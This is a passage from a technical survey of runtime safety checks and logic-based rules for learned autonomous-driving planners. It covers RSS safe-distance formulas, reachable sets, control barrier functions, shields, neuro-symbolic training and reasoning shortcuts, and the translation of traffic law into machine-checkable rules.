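Zhu and colleagues verified their fallback, a standby pendulum program, in advance, but engineers can also relax this requirement. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, which provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

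### A safe following distance

The hard part is determining when the fallback can still keep the car safe in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives explicit formulas for this in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye. The simplest case is one car following another.

Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, b_max, and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The rear car takes a response time ρ before it brakes, and the model allows it to accelerate at up to a during that time. It therefore covers up to v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of up to v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, which takes at most another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) metres. The safe distance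 is the rear car's total minus the front car's:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. After the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the four terms are 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different distances:

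| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 nearly halves the required distance, but the car can't brake any harder than before. If engineers set b_min to 6 and a wet road allows only 4, a car following at 24 metres would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s (45 km/h), even though the software kept the distance that the formula requires. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing the parameters correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them and note that wet or icy roads may need different values.

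### Why RSS is a proof about blame

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not move off while the situation is still dangerous.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction over time. If the gap is safe now, it must become dangerous before a collision can happen. At the first moment it does, the gap is just d, which is by definition long enough for the proper response. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead, and it moves off only when the gap is safe. The starting condition then holds again, so the same reasoning covers every later dangerous moment. The conclusion holds as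 long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses.

When several vehicles are nearby, each one sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest. The checker can therefore treat the vehicles one by one, which keeps the amount of computation small. The full model adds rules for sideways movement, right of way and limited visibility.

None of this prevents another driver from hitting the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with vehicles on all sides. Whatever it does, a neighbour can swerve into it, and the only way to rule this out is not to drive. They therefore prove the weaker claim that if two road users who can see each other collide, at least one failed to make the proper response and is responsible. If everybody responds properly, there are no collisions. But a manufacturer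 controls only its own cars, so it can prove only that they will not be responsible for a collision.

If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light at a crossing and the car has a green one, RSS allows the car to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and so to pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car may kill them without violating the theorem.

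Public statements about RSS have not always made this clear. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a car using it "will never cause an accident", which is true only if "cause" means legal responsibility and the assumptions hold. The 2017 announcement, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, is more careful and refers to accidents for which the car can be blamed. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for a system that goes at least as long between failures as human drivers do and eliminates unreasonable risk. RSS can help define which risks are unreasonable, but the failure rate has to be estimated from data.

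RSS fits the Simplex architecture well. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the checker switches control from the planner to the proper response when the gap becomes too small, and switches it back only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by some margin. The checker does not otherwise restrict the planner.

### Reachable sets

RSS simplifies traffic to movement along and across lanes. Reachable sets let a checker handle more general movement. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a particular moment, given limits on speed and acceleration. A pedestrian who can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 6 metres after three. The checker computes such a set for each road user at each moment and rejects any trajectory on which the car would overlap with one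 of these sets.

The sets soon become too large to drive around. After ten seconds, the pedestrian's circle is 40 metres across and blocks most streets. Checkers therefore verify a short piece of the planned trajectory followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as a stop. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) pairs each planned trajectory with a fail-safe one, and the checker tests that the fail-safe trajectory does not overlap with the worst-case positions of other road users.

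*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) justifies this method by induction. The car adopts a new plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever other road users may have moved. If no such plan exists, the car carries out the fallback it verified at the previous step. The car therefore always has a verified fallback, provided that it starts with one and that the computed sets include every position other road users can reach.

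In practice, that system assumes that other road users obey certain traffic rules, because otherwise the sets would be too large. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a language model. The check removes from the car's options any state that would break the rule on keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

### Control barrier functions

The fallbacks described so far replace the planner's command completely, which can turn a small error into hard braking. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a number h(x), calculated from the current situation x, that is zero or more when the car is in the safe set and negative outside it. The checker, usually called a safety filter here, enforces the condition

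dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where the constant α > 0 sets how fast the car may use up its margin. Suppose h is the distance to the car ahead beyond some minimum, and α is 0.5 per second. With 10 metres of margin, the gap may shrink at up to 5 m/s. With 2 metres left, it may shrink at only 1 m/s. The margin can then never fall faster than h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

If the planner's command u_plan violates the condition, the filter looks for the command u that satisfies the condition and minimises ‖u − u_plan‖². As *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains, for many systems this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The filter works with any planner and changes the command only as much as the condition requires.

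However, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. A car closing at 10 m/s with 2 metres of margin would have to slow to a closing speed of 1 m/s instantly, which no brake can do. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which a solution always exists for systems with linear dynamics. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) note in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that no general method produces a valid barrier function when controls have limits, so engineers often use candidate functions that are not guaranteed to be valid.

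Xu and colleagues' own solution takes an idea from Simplex. They imagine all vehicles braking to a standstill along their routes, and define the barrier as the smallest clearance during this manoeuvre. As long as this clearance is not negative, braking is a valid option, so the filter always has a permissible command.

### Shields

A shield restricts the car to actions computed in advance to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts with a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never enters on red". It adds an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do. A program then treats driving as a game between the car and the environment, and finds all states from which the car can always keep to the rule, whatever the environment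 does. The shield allows only actions that keep the car among those states.

Their simplest example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres per second. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Similarly, a shield would slow a car well before it reached a cliff, while it still had room to stop.

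Engineers can place the shield before the learner, to list the safe actions it can choose from, or after it, to replace unsafe choices. A shield placed after the learner also works on a network that is already trained, but it has to stay in place permanently because the network may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. The construction counts any behavior the abstraction excludes as a win for the shield, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real environment behaves that way.

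| Method | What the checker tests | What happens when the test fails | Assumption it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | distance to each road user | braking at a set minimum rate | others stay within the set limits |
| Reachable sets | overlap with any position others could reach | last verified fail-safe manoeuvre | the sets leave out no possible movement |
| Barrier function | how fast the safety margin shrinks | smallest sufficient change to the command | a permissible command always exists |
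| Shield | whether the rule can still be kept after this action | a different, permitted action | the abstraction covers the real environment |

Shields allow the widest range of rules, but the game has to be small enough to solve. Even the water tank leads to a game with 602 states. Reachable sets and barrier functions handle continuous positions and speeds directly. But the most exact form of reachability analysis also becomes impractical in traffic, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the scene.

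### Results with learned planners

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained networks to drive through a simulated roundabout with 16 vehicles and a junction with 12. They deliberately took ten networks from an early stage of training, when these still drove fast and crashed often, and ran them with different filters:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
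|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Best barrier that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Accept the command or brake | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier based on braking to a standstill | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

All five one-step barrier designs, whether from earlier work or the study's own variations, still allowed collisions, and each collision followed a moment when the filter had no permissible command. The methods in the last two rows were equally safe, but the barrier used its fallback about a twentieth as often as the other method. The check did not slow traffic down, and more vehicles reached their exits because fewer crashed. However, the filter's most cautious setting reduced the flow from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second.

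These runs total only 14 vehicle-hours, so the zeros are weak statistical evidence, and the proof is stronger. The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, broadcast their positions and routes without delay, and move exactly as a simple model predicts. The first two assumptions do not hold on a street with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

The filter was also useful for training. Xu and colleagues continued to train the networks with the filter in place and penalised them whenever it intervened. The networks had no collisions during this stage. They still needed the filter afterwards, because without it they had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, though this was down from 0.89 before the extra training.

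Checks on end-to-end planners have had more modest results. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that refines the trajectories of VAD, an end-to-end planner. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, and route completion rose by 15.8 percentage points. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the layer's check for overlap with other objects raised collisions from 10 to 17. The check helps, but more than five collisions per kilometre is far too many for a safety guarantee.

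*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) steers the planner towards safe trajectories while it generates them, instead of rejecting unsafe ones afterwards. This reduced catastrophic failures on a benchmark by 48%, so about half remained.

A check based on braking also offers less protection against people who walk into a robot. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a shield on robots moving among people. Collisions with a person in front of the robot, which stopping would have prevented, fell by at least 82%. Collisions with people who crossed from the side or from behind fell by 35% for one learned controller and 76% for the other.

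### Dependence on perception

Every proof in this section applies only to the positions and speeds that the perception system reports, so none covers a pedestrian the system misses. In the CW-Net road test, the emergency brake could save the cyclist only because its own sensing had detected something. A false detection is also dangerous because it can make the car brake hard in front of a following vehicle.

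Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by proposing three redundant perception subsystems that use different technologies and take a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. Suppose each subsystem makes a dangerous miss with probability at most p per hour, and likewise a dangerous false detection, and that any two make the same kind of error together with probability at most c·p², where c is 1 if their errors are independent. The vote is then wrong with probability at most 6·c·p² per hour. Their target of less than one error in a billion hours then requires p to be only about 10⁻⁵, which testers can check with roughly 10⁵ hours of recorded driving.

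The weak point is c. If fog or an unusual object makes joint errors a hundred times more common than chance, the bound is 60 times the target. The same 10⁵ hours of testing cannot rule this out. Even if no joint error occurs in that time, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is below about one in 33,000 hours, while the calculation requires a rate about 300,000 times lower. The claim of independence therefore depends on an engineering argument, for instance that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Commercial cars have the same problem of shared failures.

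Another reply is to apply the Simplex idea to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this and lets the learned perception system and the safety layer exchange information. It notes that duplicating a learned component gives little protection against design faults that both copies share, so the backup should use a different algorithm or sensor. Detecting a solid obstacle is also easier to verify than recognising a cyclist, but it provides less of the information the rules need. RSS, for example, uses different limits for pedestrians and cars.

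### Drivers who break the assumptions

In the first RSS example, the rear car's 43-metre following distance is based on the assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may hit it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h), even if neither the checker nor the fallback malfunctions.

RSS softens this by requiring the car to avoid a collision when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without causing another collision. This helps only when there is room to steer or brake, so it does not extend the proof. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that the proofs require all road users to meet certain constraints.

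Hidden road users make it harder to choose assumptions. A car that had to allow for a speeding vehicle behind every building could never join a main road. RSS therefore lets designers assume that hidden vehicles keep to reasonable speeds and that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not dash out, so the guarantee does not cover a child who does. Designers can choose a stricter assumption, but the car must then slow down beside every parked vehicle.

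Some checkers make stronger assumptions than their role suggests. *Mosaic* (2026) applies the same checker to trajectories from a learned planner and a rule-based planner, which makes it easy to trace each rejection to its source. But the checker assumes that other vehicles will keep their present velocity, which is false whenever one brakes. The check can reduce collisions in ordinary traffic but does not prove safety in the worst case.

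### The cost of caution

A car that allows for the worst possible behaviour by everyone else obstructs traffic. In the RSS example, if the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance at 20 m/s would be 68 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The formulas can also require braking when steering would be enough. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that braking and steering together may prevent a collision that braking alone cannot.

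*SAFER* (2026) shows how this cost can appear in driving tests, although its safety gain came from retraining, not a checker. The retrained planner hit 5.5 pedestrians per 100 kilometres, down from 8.8, but got stuck in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%. Filters alone can cause a similar problem. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how a filter can stop a system in the wrong place when the original controller would have reached its goal. The checker is still working correctly in such a case, because standing still breaks no rule about collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore proposes a further check on whether the car can still complete its trip.

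A well-designed check can reduce collisions without keeping the car far from everything. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield sharply reduced collisions while often allowing smaller gaps than before, because it intervened only when an action was about to become unsafe. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter when the planner is less confident. In preliminary tests with small racing cars, this filter was as fast as the most permissive one in familiar conditions and as safe as the strictest one elsewhere. The approach assumes that the planner's confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions. That behaviour is itself learned, so the assumption needs evidence.

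### When stopping is not safe

Most proofs for road vehicles treat a stopped car as safe. Under RSS, a car that brakes within the permitted limit is not responsible if someone hits it from behind, but its passengers may still be hurt. A car that stops on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is in a worse position than the one it was trying to avoid. Xu and colleagues' fallback is safe in their simulation because all the vehicles brake together, which human drivers would not do.

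Aircraft have an easier fallback than cars. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling them and pulling up, but no single manoeuvre is as widely useful on the road.

One answer is to choose a different safe state for each type of road. In *SanDRA*, the car can keep moving at the end of a fail-safe plan for a motorway. It follows the vehicle ahead using a cruise controller proved correct. This works as long as the fault lies in the planner. If the cameras or radar have failed, the cruise controller may not be able to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead.

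Pulling over onto the hard shoulder would take the car out of traffic. Mehmood and colleagues' method could in principle check this manoeuvre while the car drives, without a proof in advance. But the car would have to find a free stretch of shoulder, predict the traffic beside it and steer across a lane, which requires much of the perception and planning that the fallback was meant to avoid.

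## Traffic rules and logic inside the learning system

A checker rejects a planner's bad trajectories but doesn't improve the planner. Engineers can also build rules into the learning system itself, to influence what the network learns or to limit what it can output. Whether a rule always holds or only tends to hold depends on where in the system it is applied.

### A penalty during training

Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Engineers can add a second term that grows when the outputs break a rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a common version called the Semantic Loss:

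penalty = −log Σ p(c | x)

Here x is the camera image, c is a combination of concepts such as "red light, no pedestrian", and p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to c. The sum covers only combinations consistent with the rule and the correct action.

For example, a network may be trained with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go" on an image for which the correct action is to stop. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, 0.08. If the network gives both a probability of 0.1, the combined probability falls to 0.19 and the penalty rises to 1.66. Training therefore pushes the network to assign a high probability to at least one reason for stopping.

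This is a soft constraint. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the penalty multiplied by μ, a weight the designers choose, so it can leave some violations if they allow a better fit elsewhere. The rule is not enforced after training, so even a network that reached zero penalty on its training images could break it on new ones.

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often networks break simple rules about traffic scenes. They wrote 243 rules for 22 driving videos in which every road user and traffic light is labelled by type, action and location. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. They trained six video networks without the rules, and more than 90% of each network's predictions broke at least one rule.

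That figure may exaggerate the danger. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, because every box must contain a road user or light and nearly all of these must have a location. The average prediction broke about two rules, so many violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. But all six networks also labelled some lights both red and green at once.

Penalizing the networks for breaking rules usually improved their detection scores but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. The penalty used fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) gives the example of a rule that nothing is both moving and stopped. If the network gives both labels a score of 0.9, "not moving" and "not stopped" are each 0.1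 true. One version of fuzzy logic gives "not moving or not stopped" the larger of the two values, so the rule is 0.1 true and the penalty is 0.9.

Stoian and colleagues found that such penalties help most when labelled data are scarce. With 20% of the labels, the best version raised the detection score from 26.8 to 30.8. With all the labels, the same version lowered it from 33.4 to 32.2, while another raised it to 34.4. A penalty can make up for some missing data, but these results don't justify relying on it to enforce a rule.

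### Outputs that cannot break the rule

Designers can make a rule a hard constraint by placing it between the network and the output. In DeepProbLog, one of the systems that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network estimates the probabilities of the concepts, and a logic layer computes the probability of each action by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that permit it. An action that no combination permits gets a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are.

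The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept, so 21 concepts give about two million. DeepProbLog avoids listing them by converting the rules into a more compact structure, which works well for many rule sets but not all.

Giunchiglia and colleagues enforced their 243 rules by correcting the network's output with a logic solver. The solver took about a millisecond to find the label changes that satisfied every rule with the lowest total weight. Detection scores fell slightly when every change had the same weight, but stayed the same or improved when changes to labels the network usually got right had more weight. The best network combined a penalty with this correction. It never broke a rule and scored 31.8, compared with 30.8 for the same network without either.

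The solver guarantees that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct. If a light is red and the network labels it both red and green, the solver removes one of the labels, and it may remove the red one. The corrected output then satisfies all 243 rules but wrongly indicates to the planner that the car can enter the junction.

Rules can also restrict a planner's actions while it learns. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2023), Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah trained a network to choose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right on a simulated motorway. At each step, a program in Prolog, a language for writing logical rules, listed the safe actions, and the network chose one. Moving left, for example, counted as safe only if there was a lane on the left with no nearby vehicle in it.

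During 1,500 training runs, the restricted network received no penalties for collisions or for leaving the road. Its reward also settled after about 500 runs, compared with 970 for an ordinary network. Sharifi and colleagues then switched the rules off and tested both networks in 50 runs in each direction:

| | Ordinary network | Trained with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, left to right | 14 | 2 |
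| Collisions, right to left | 5 | 3 |
| Left the road, left to right | 0 | 0 |
| Left the road, right to left | 33 | 0 |
| Lane changes, left to right | 204 | 43 |

The network had clearly learned some of the caution in the rules, but nothing enforced the rules once they were switched off. The difference between 5 and 3 collisions could easily be due to chance. The other vehicles replayed recorded drives from a German motorway and could not react to the car, so some collisions were unavoidable and neither column predicts a real collision rate.

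Even with the rules switched on, the guarantee is weaker than that of the shields described earlier, which allow an action only if the car can still obey the rule afterwards. These Prolog rules check only which spaces are free now. They always allow the car to stay in its lane, assuming that a separate speed controller will keep it from hitting the car ahead. When the gap D is too small, that controller commands a deceleration of v²/(2D). At 30 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, this is 22.5 m/s², about twice what a car's brakes can achieve.

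### Reasoning about what the network sees

A logic program can also correct perception before the planner uses it. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025) converts the objects that a vision network detects into facts and applies Prolog rules about how traffic normally behaves. For instance, if vehicles are crossing the junction in front of the car, the car's light must be red, even if the network has missed it.

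He tested this on recordings from the simulator CARLA, in bad weather that was absent from the vision network's training data. In a recording with 100 other road users, the rules raised accuracy on traffic lights from 48% to 95%. In one with 200, accuracy rose less, from 76% to 84%, because fewer images showed behaviour that the rules could use. He also used rules to detect blocked lanes from the way other cars moved, which raised accuracy from 49% to 100% in one recording and from 93% to 100% in another.

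These are large gains, but each traffic-light recording lasted only a couple of minutes, and simulated drivers are more predictable than real ones. The program always applies its rules, even though they describe only what usually happens. If another driver runs a red light, the program could misclassify the car's own green light as red, which might cause needless braking. Mistaking a red light for green would be worse, so a careful designer would let such rules add a red-light detection but never remove one.

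Giunchiglia and colleagues were similarly careful about what their rules assume. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people do not always obey it. A perception system made to follow that rule would tend to miss pedestrians crossing elsewhere, who are in particular danger.

### Rules learned from examples

People wrote all the rules described so far. Inductive logic programming instead searches for rules that cover a set of positive examples and exclude the negative ones. In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi and Fallah (2023) used it to obtain ten rules for motorway driving. Each rule came from about 1,000 labelled situations, and the slowest took four seconds to find. Under one rule, moving right is unsafe if there is a vehicle or no valid lane on the right.

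One study compared lane-change rules with a network that had learned lane changes from over 160,000 recorded examples. In 50 runs in each direction, the car had no collisions when it followed the rules. With the network, it had 6 in the direction the network was trained on and 8 in the other. The car also averaged a higher speed with the rules, about 117 km/h compared with 110, because it changed lanes to overtake, which it hardly ever did with the network.

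The name "imitation learning" is misleading because only the network learned from recorded human driving. Sharifi and Fallah derived the rules from situations they had constructed and labelled using their own knowledge of driving, so the search recovered rules they already had in mind. They say the method performs poorly on mislabelled examples, which any large set of real recordings would contain.

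A program that strictly applies a learned rule will always obey it, but the rule itself may be wrong. All ten rules fitted their examples perfectly, but the examples may have left out a dangerous exception. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 3% per run. The rules can also exclude every option. One treats staying in the lane as dangerous when a faster car is close behind, and others treat moving left or right as dangerous when a faster car is approaching in that lane. In dense traffic all of these can apply at once, so somebody has to decide which rule to override.

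A large network can also be trained on examples without being given the rules. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested this with vision-language models on SDD-OIA, a synthetic set of dashcam images. The models must decide which of four actions (forward, stop, left, right) are safe under several interacting traffic rules. The paper reports that models trained only on images and correct actions struggled to learn the rules. The training did help them recognise objects in unfamiliar images, which suggests using such models for perception and keeping the rules explicit.

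### Reasoning shortcuts

All these designs assume that the network's concepts match their names. In the Semantic Loss example, the network gave a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. Swapping the two numbers would not have changed the penalty. Training on correct actions therefore does not teach the network to distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

Suppose it learns to report every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should, and it still obeys the rule. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut: the network gives correct answers that satisfy the rules while misidentifying the concepts in them. The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody adds a rule that treats the two concepts differently. Their example is an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

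| What is on the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Correct action in an emergency | What the ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

The logic layer makes no errors in any of the three rows, but in the second it applies a correct rule to a false fact, so the car drives at a pedestrian.

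Marconato and colleagues prove that whenever different combinations of concepts lead to the same action, a network can reach the best possible training score with the wrong concepts, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Testing the actions will not reveal the wrong concepts, since the actions are all correct.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) analyses which shortcuts a set of rules permits. Engineers could find some of them by searching for symmetries in the rules, such as swapping "pedestrian" and "red light". For yes-or-no concepts, symmetries account for every shortcut only if the permitted combinations form an affine coset, a type of set whose size is always a power of two. Here, three combinations call for stopping (red light, pedestrian, or both). Three is not a power of two, so symmetries do not account for some shortcuts, such as reporting both concepts whenever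 either is present.

A shortcut also undermines two of the main reasons for using explicit concepts. The car's explanation would be "red light" when it had stopped for a child. And as with CW-Net's cyclist concept, a proof about the "pedestrian" unit would be useless if that unit never responded to pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if the system only needs to act correctly under fixed rules, but the rules will change when a manufacturer updates its software or enters a new country.

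### Evidence from driving data, and remedies

The best evidence on real driving images comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with which actions are safe. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained DeepProbLog on the action labels alone. Its F1 score was 72% for the actions but only 34% for the concepts. It was also highly confident in its wrong concepts, with a calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 84%.

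Some concept errors may occur because objects in dashcam images are small or rare, not because the network took a shortcut. The cause is clearer in a controlled test where networks had to add two handwritten digits after training on pairs chosen so that only the meaning of zero was certain. The networks got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the individual digits.

BEARS trains several networks one after another and averages their answers, without trying to remove shortcuts. It rewards each network for correct actions and for concepts that differ from those of earlier networks. If one network labels a pedestrian as a red light and another labels a red light as a pedestrian, the average is uncertain about both. Where the rules and data leave only one possible meaning, as with a green light in the simplest version of the task, the networks give the same answer and the average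 stays confident.

On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error from 84% to 58% across all concepts, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts that determine whether to drive on or stop. Five to ten networks were enough, although each one adds training time. An ambulance can be made to stop if its model gives "pedestrian" a probability of one half, but not if the model predicts only a red light with full certainty. But 58% is still a large error, and BEARS does not establish which of the competing meanings is right.

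The direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, as for CW-Net, but labelling is expensive. BEARS can reduce the number of labels needed by showing which ones matter most. In a test with simple coloured shapes, labelling the 50 objects whose predictions were most uncertain raised concept accuracy above 90%, while accuracy levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) trains the network to classify new inputs by their similarity to prototypes, which are labelled examples of each concept. Only a few are needed per concept. On a digit task built to cause shortcuts, this raised one system's concept accuracy from 13% to 95%. It also improved the concepts learned on BDD-OIA. Even if a few examples teach a network to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, it may still fail to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair or behind an umbrella.

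### Writing traffic law as logic

Suppose the concepts are right. Somebody still has to turn the law into rules that a computer can apply. The temporal logic used for shields suits many traffic rules. The rule about waiting at a red light can be written as

G((red ∧ ¬inside) → (¬inside W green))

where "inside" means that the car is in the junction. G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". W, known as "weak until", means that the first condition holds until the second becomes true, or for ever if it never does. In words: whenever the light is red and the car has not entered the junction, it stays out until the light is green.

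The formula is precise but leaves out the law's exceptions. For example, a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. Most American states also allow a right turn on red after a full stop, while most European countries forbid it unless a sign permits it. Each exception adds a concept that the network must recognise, such as "officer waving us on", and another opportunity for it to learn a shortcut.

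Other laws have no obvious formula. German traffic law requires "constant caution and mutual consideration" from everyone on the road. A programmer can replace this with minimum distances and maximum speeds, as RSS does, but those numbers are the programmer's interpretation. A court may disagree with it, so proving that the car keeps to these limits would not prove that it obeys the law.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the translation easier to check. Irvine (2023) presents a structured form of natural language for the rules of the road, which people can read and testers can use as criteria for judging an automated car. Grabowski and Wang, from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and a Fraunhofer institute, propose an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relations, that includes traffic law. It supports the driving AI's decisions and lets engineers trace them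 to particular rules. Someone still has to decide what a vague law means, but both approaches let others see that decision.

### Rulebooks for conflicting rules

Rules also conflict. If a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line, the car must either cross the line or wait, possibly for hours. Engineers at nuTonomy, which later became part of Motional, proposed rulebooks for such cases in 2019. A rulebook ranks its rules, and each rule has a score for how badly a trajectory violates it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more severely, it violates some higher-ranked rule less severely.

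With the ranking "avoid collisions, then stay behind solid lines, then make progress", the car waits behind the van. If the last two rules are swapped, it drives round the van when the other lane is clear. But it will also cross a solid line to save one second, because under a strict ranking no amount of line-crossing can outweigh even a small loss of progress. To prevent this, the designers could count a delay as a violation only after, say, 30 seconds. Ranking the rules turns a conflict between laws into choices about order and thresholds, which people can inspect and debate.

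A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. If two are unranked, some trajectories can't be compared, and the designers can let the planner choose between them. A rulebook guarantees that the planner picks one of the least bad trajectories it considered, provided it predicted their consequences correctly. The car may still break any given rule, and it will break even the top one if every available trajectory does.

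### A commercial attempt

Companies have started to sell traffic law as software. In 2024, the supplier HELLA and the testing company TÜV Rheinland announced a "Traffic Rule Engine" that, according to HELLA (2024), contains the local rules and can receive updates over the air. *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* (Tarre, 2026) reported in May that HELLA's venture Ignite had begun a project with Oxford Semantic Technologies, a software company owned by Samsung.

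The project uses RDFox, a database that stores facts as a network of relations and derives new facts by logical rules. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, the software runs in simulation, compares what the car does with machine-readable traffic laws and records which rules led to each conclusion. Felix Kortmann, Ignite's technology chief, says this gives manufacturers "deterministic evidence" of safe and legal behaviour for European type approval and reduces the need to code the rules by hand for each market. The programme entry for his talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) described differences in traffic law as a key obstacle to expanding across countries.

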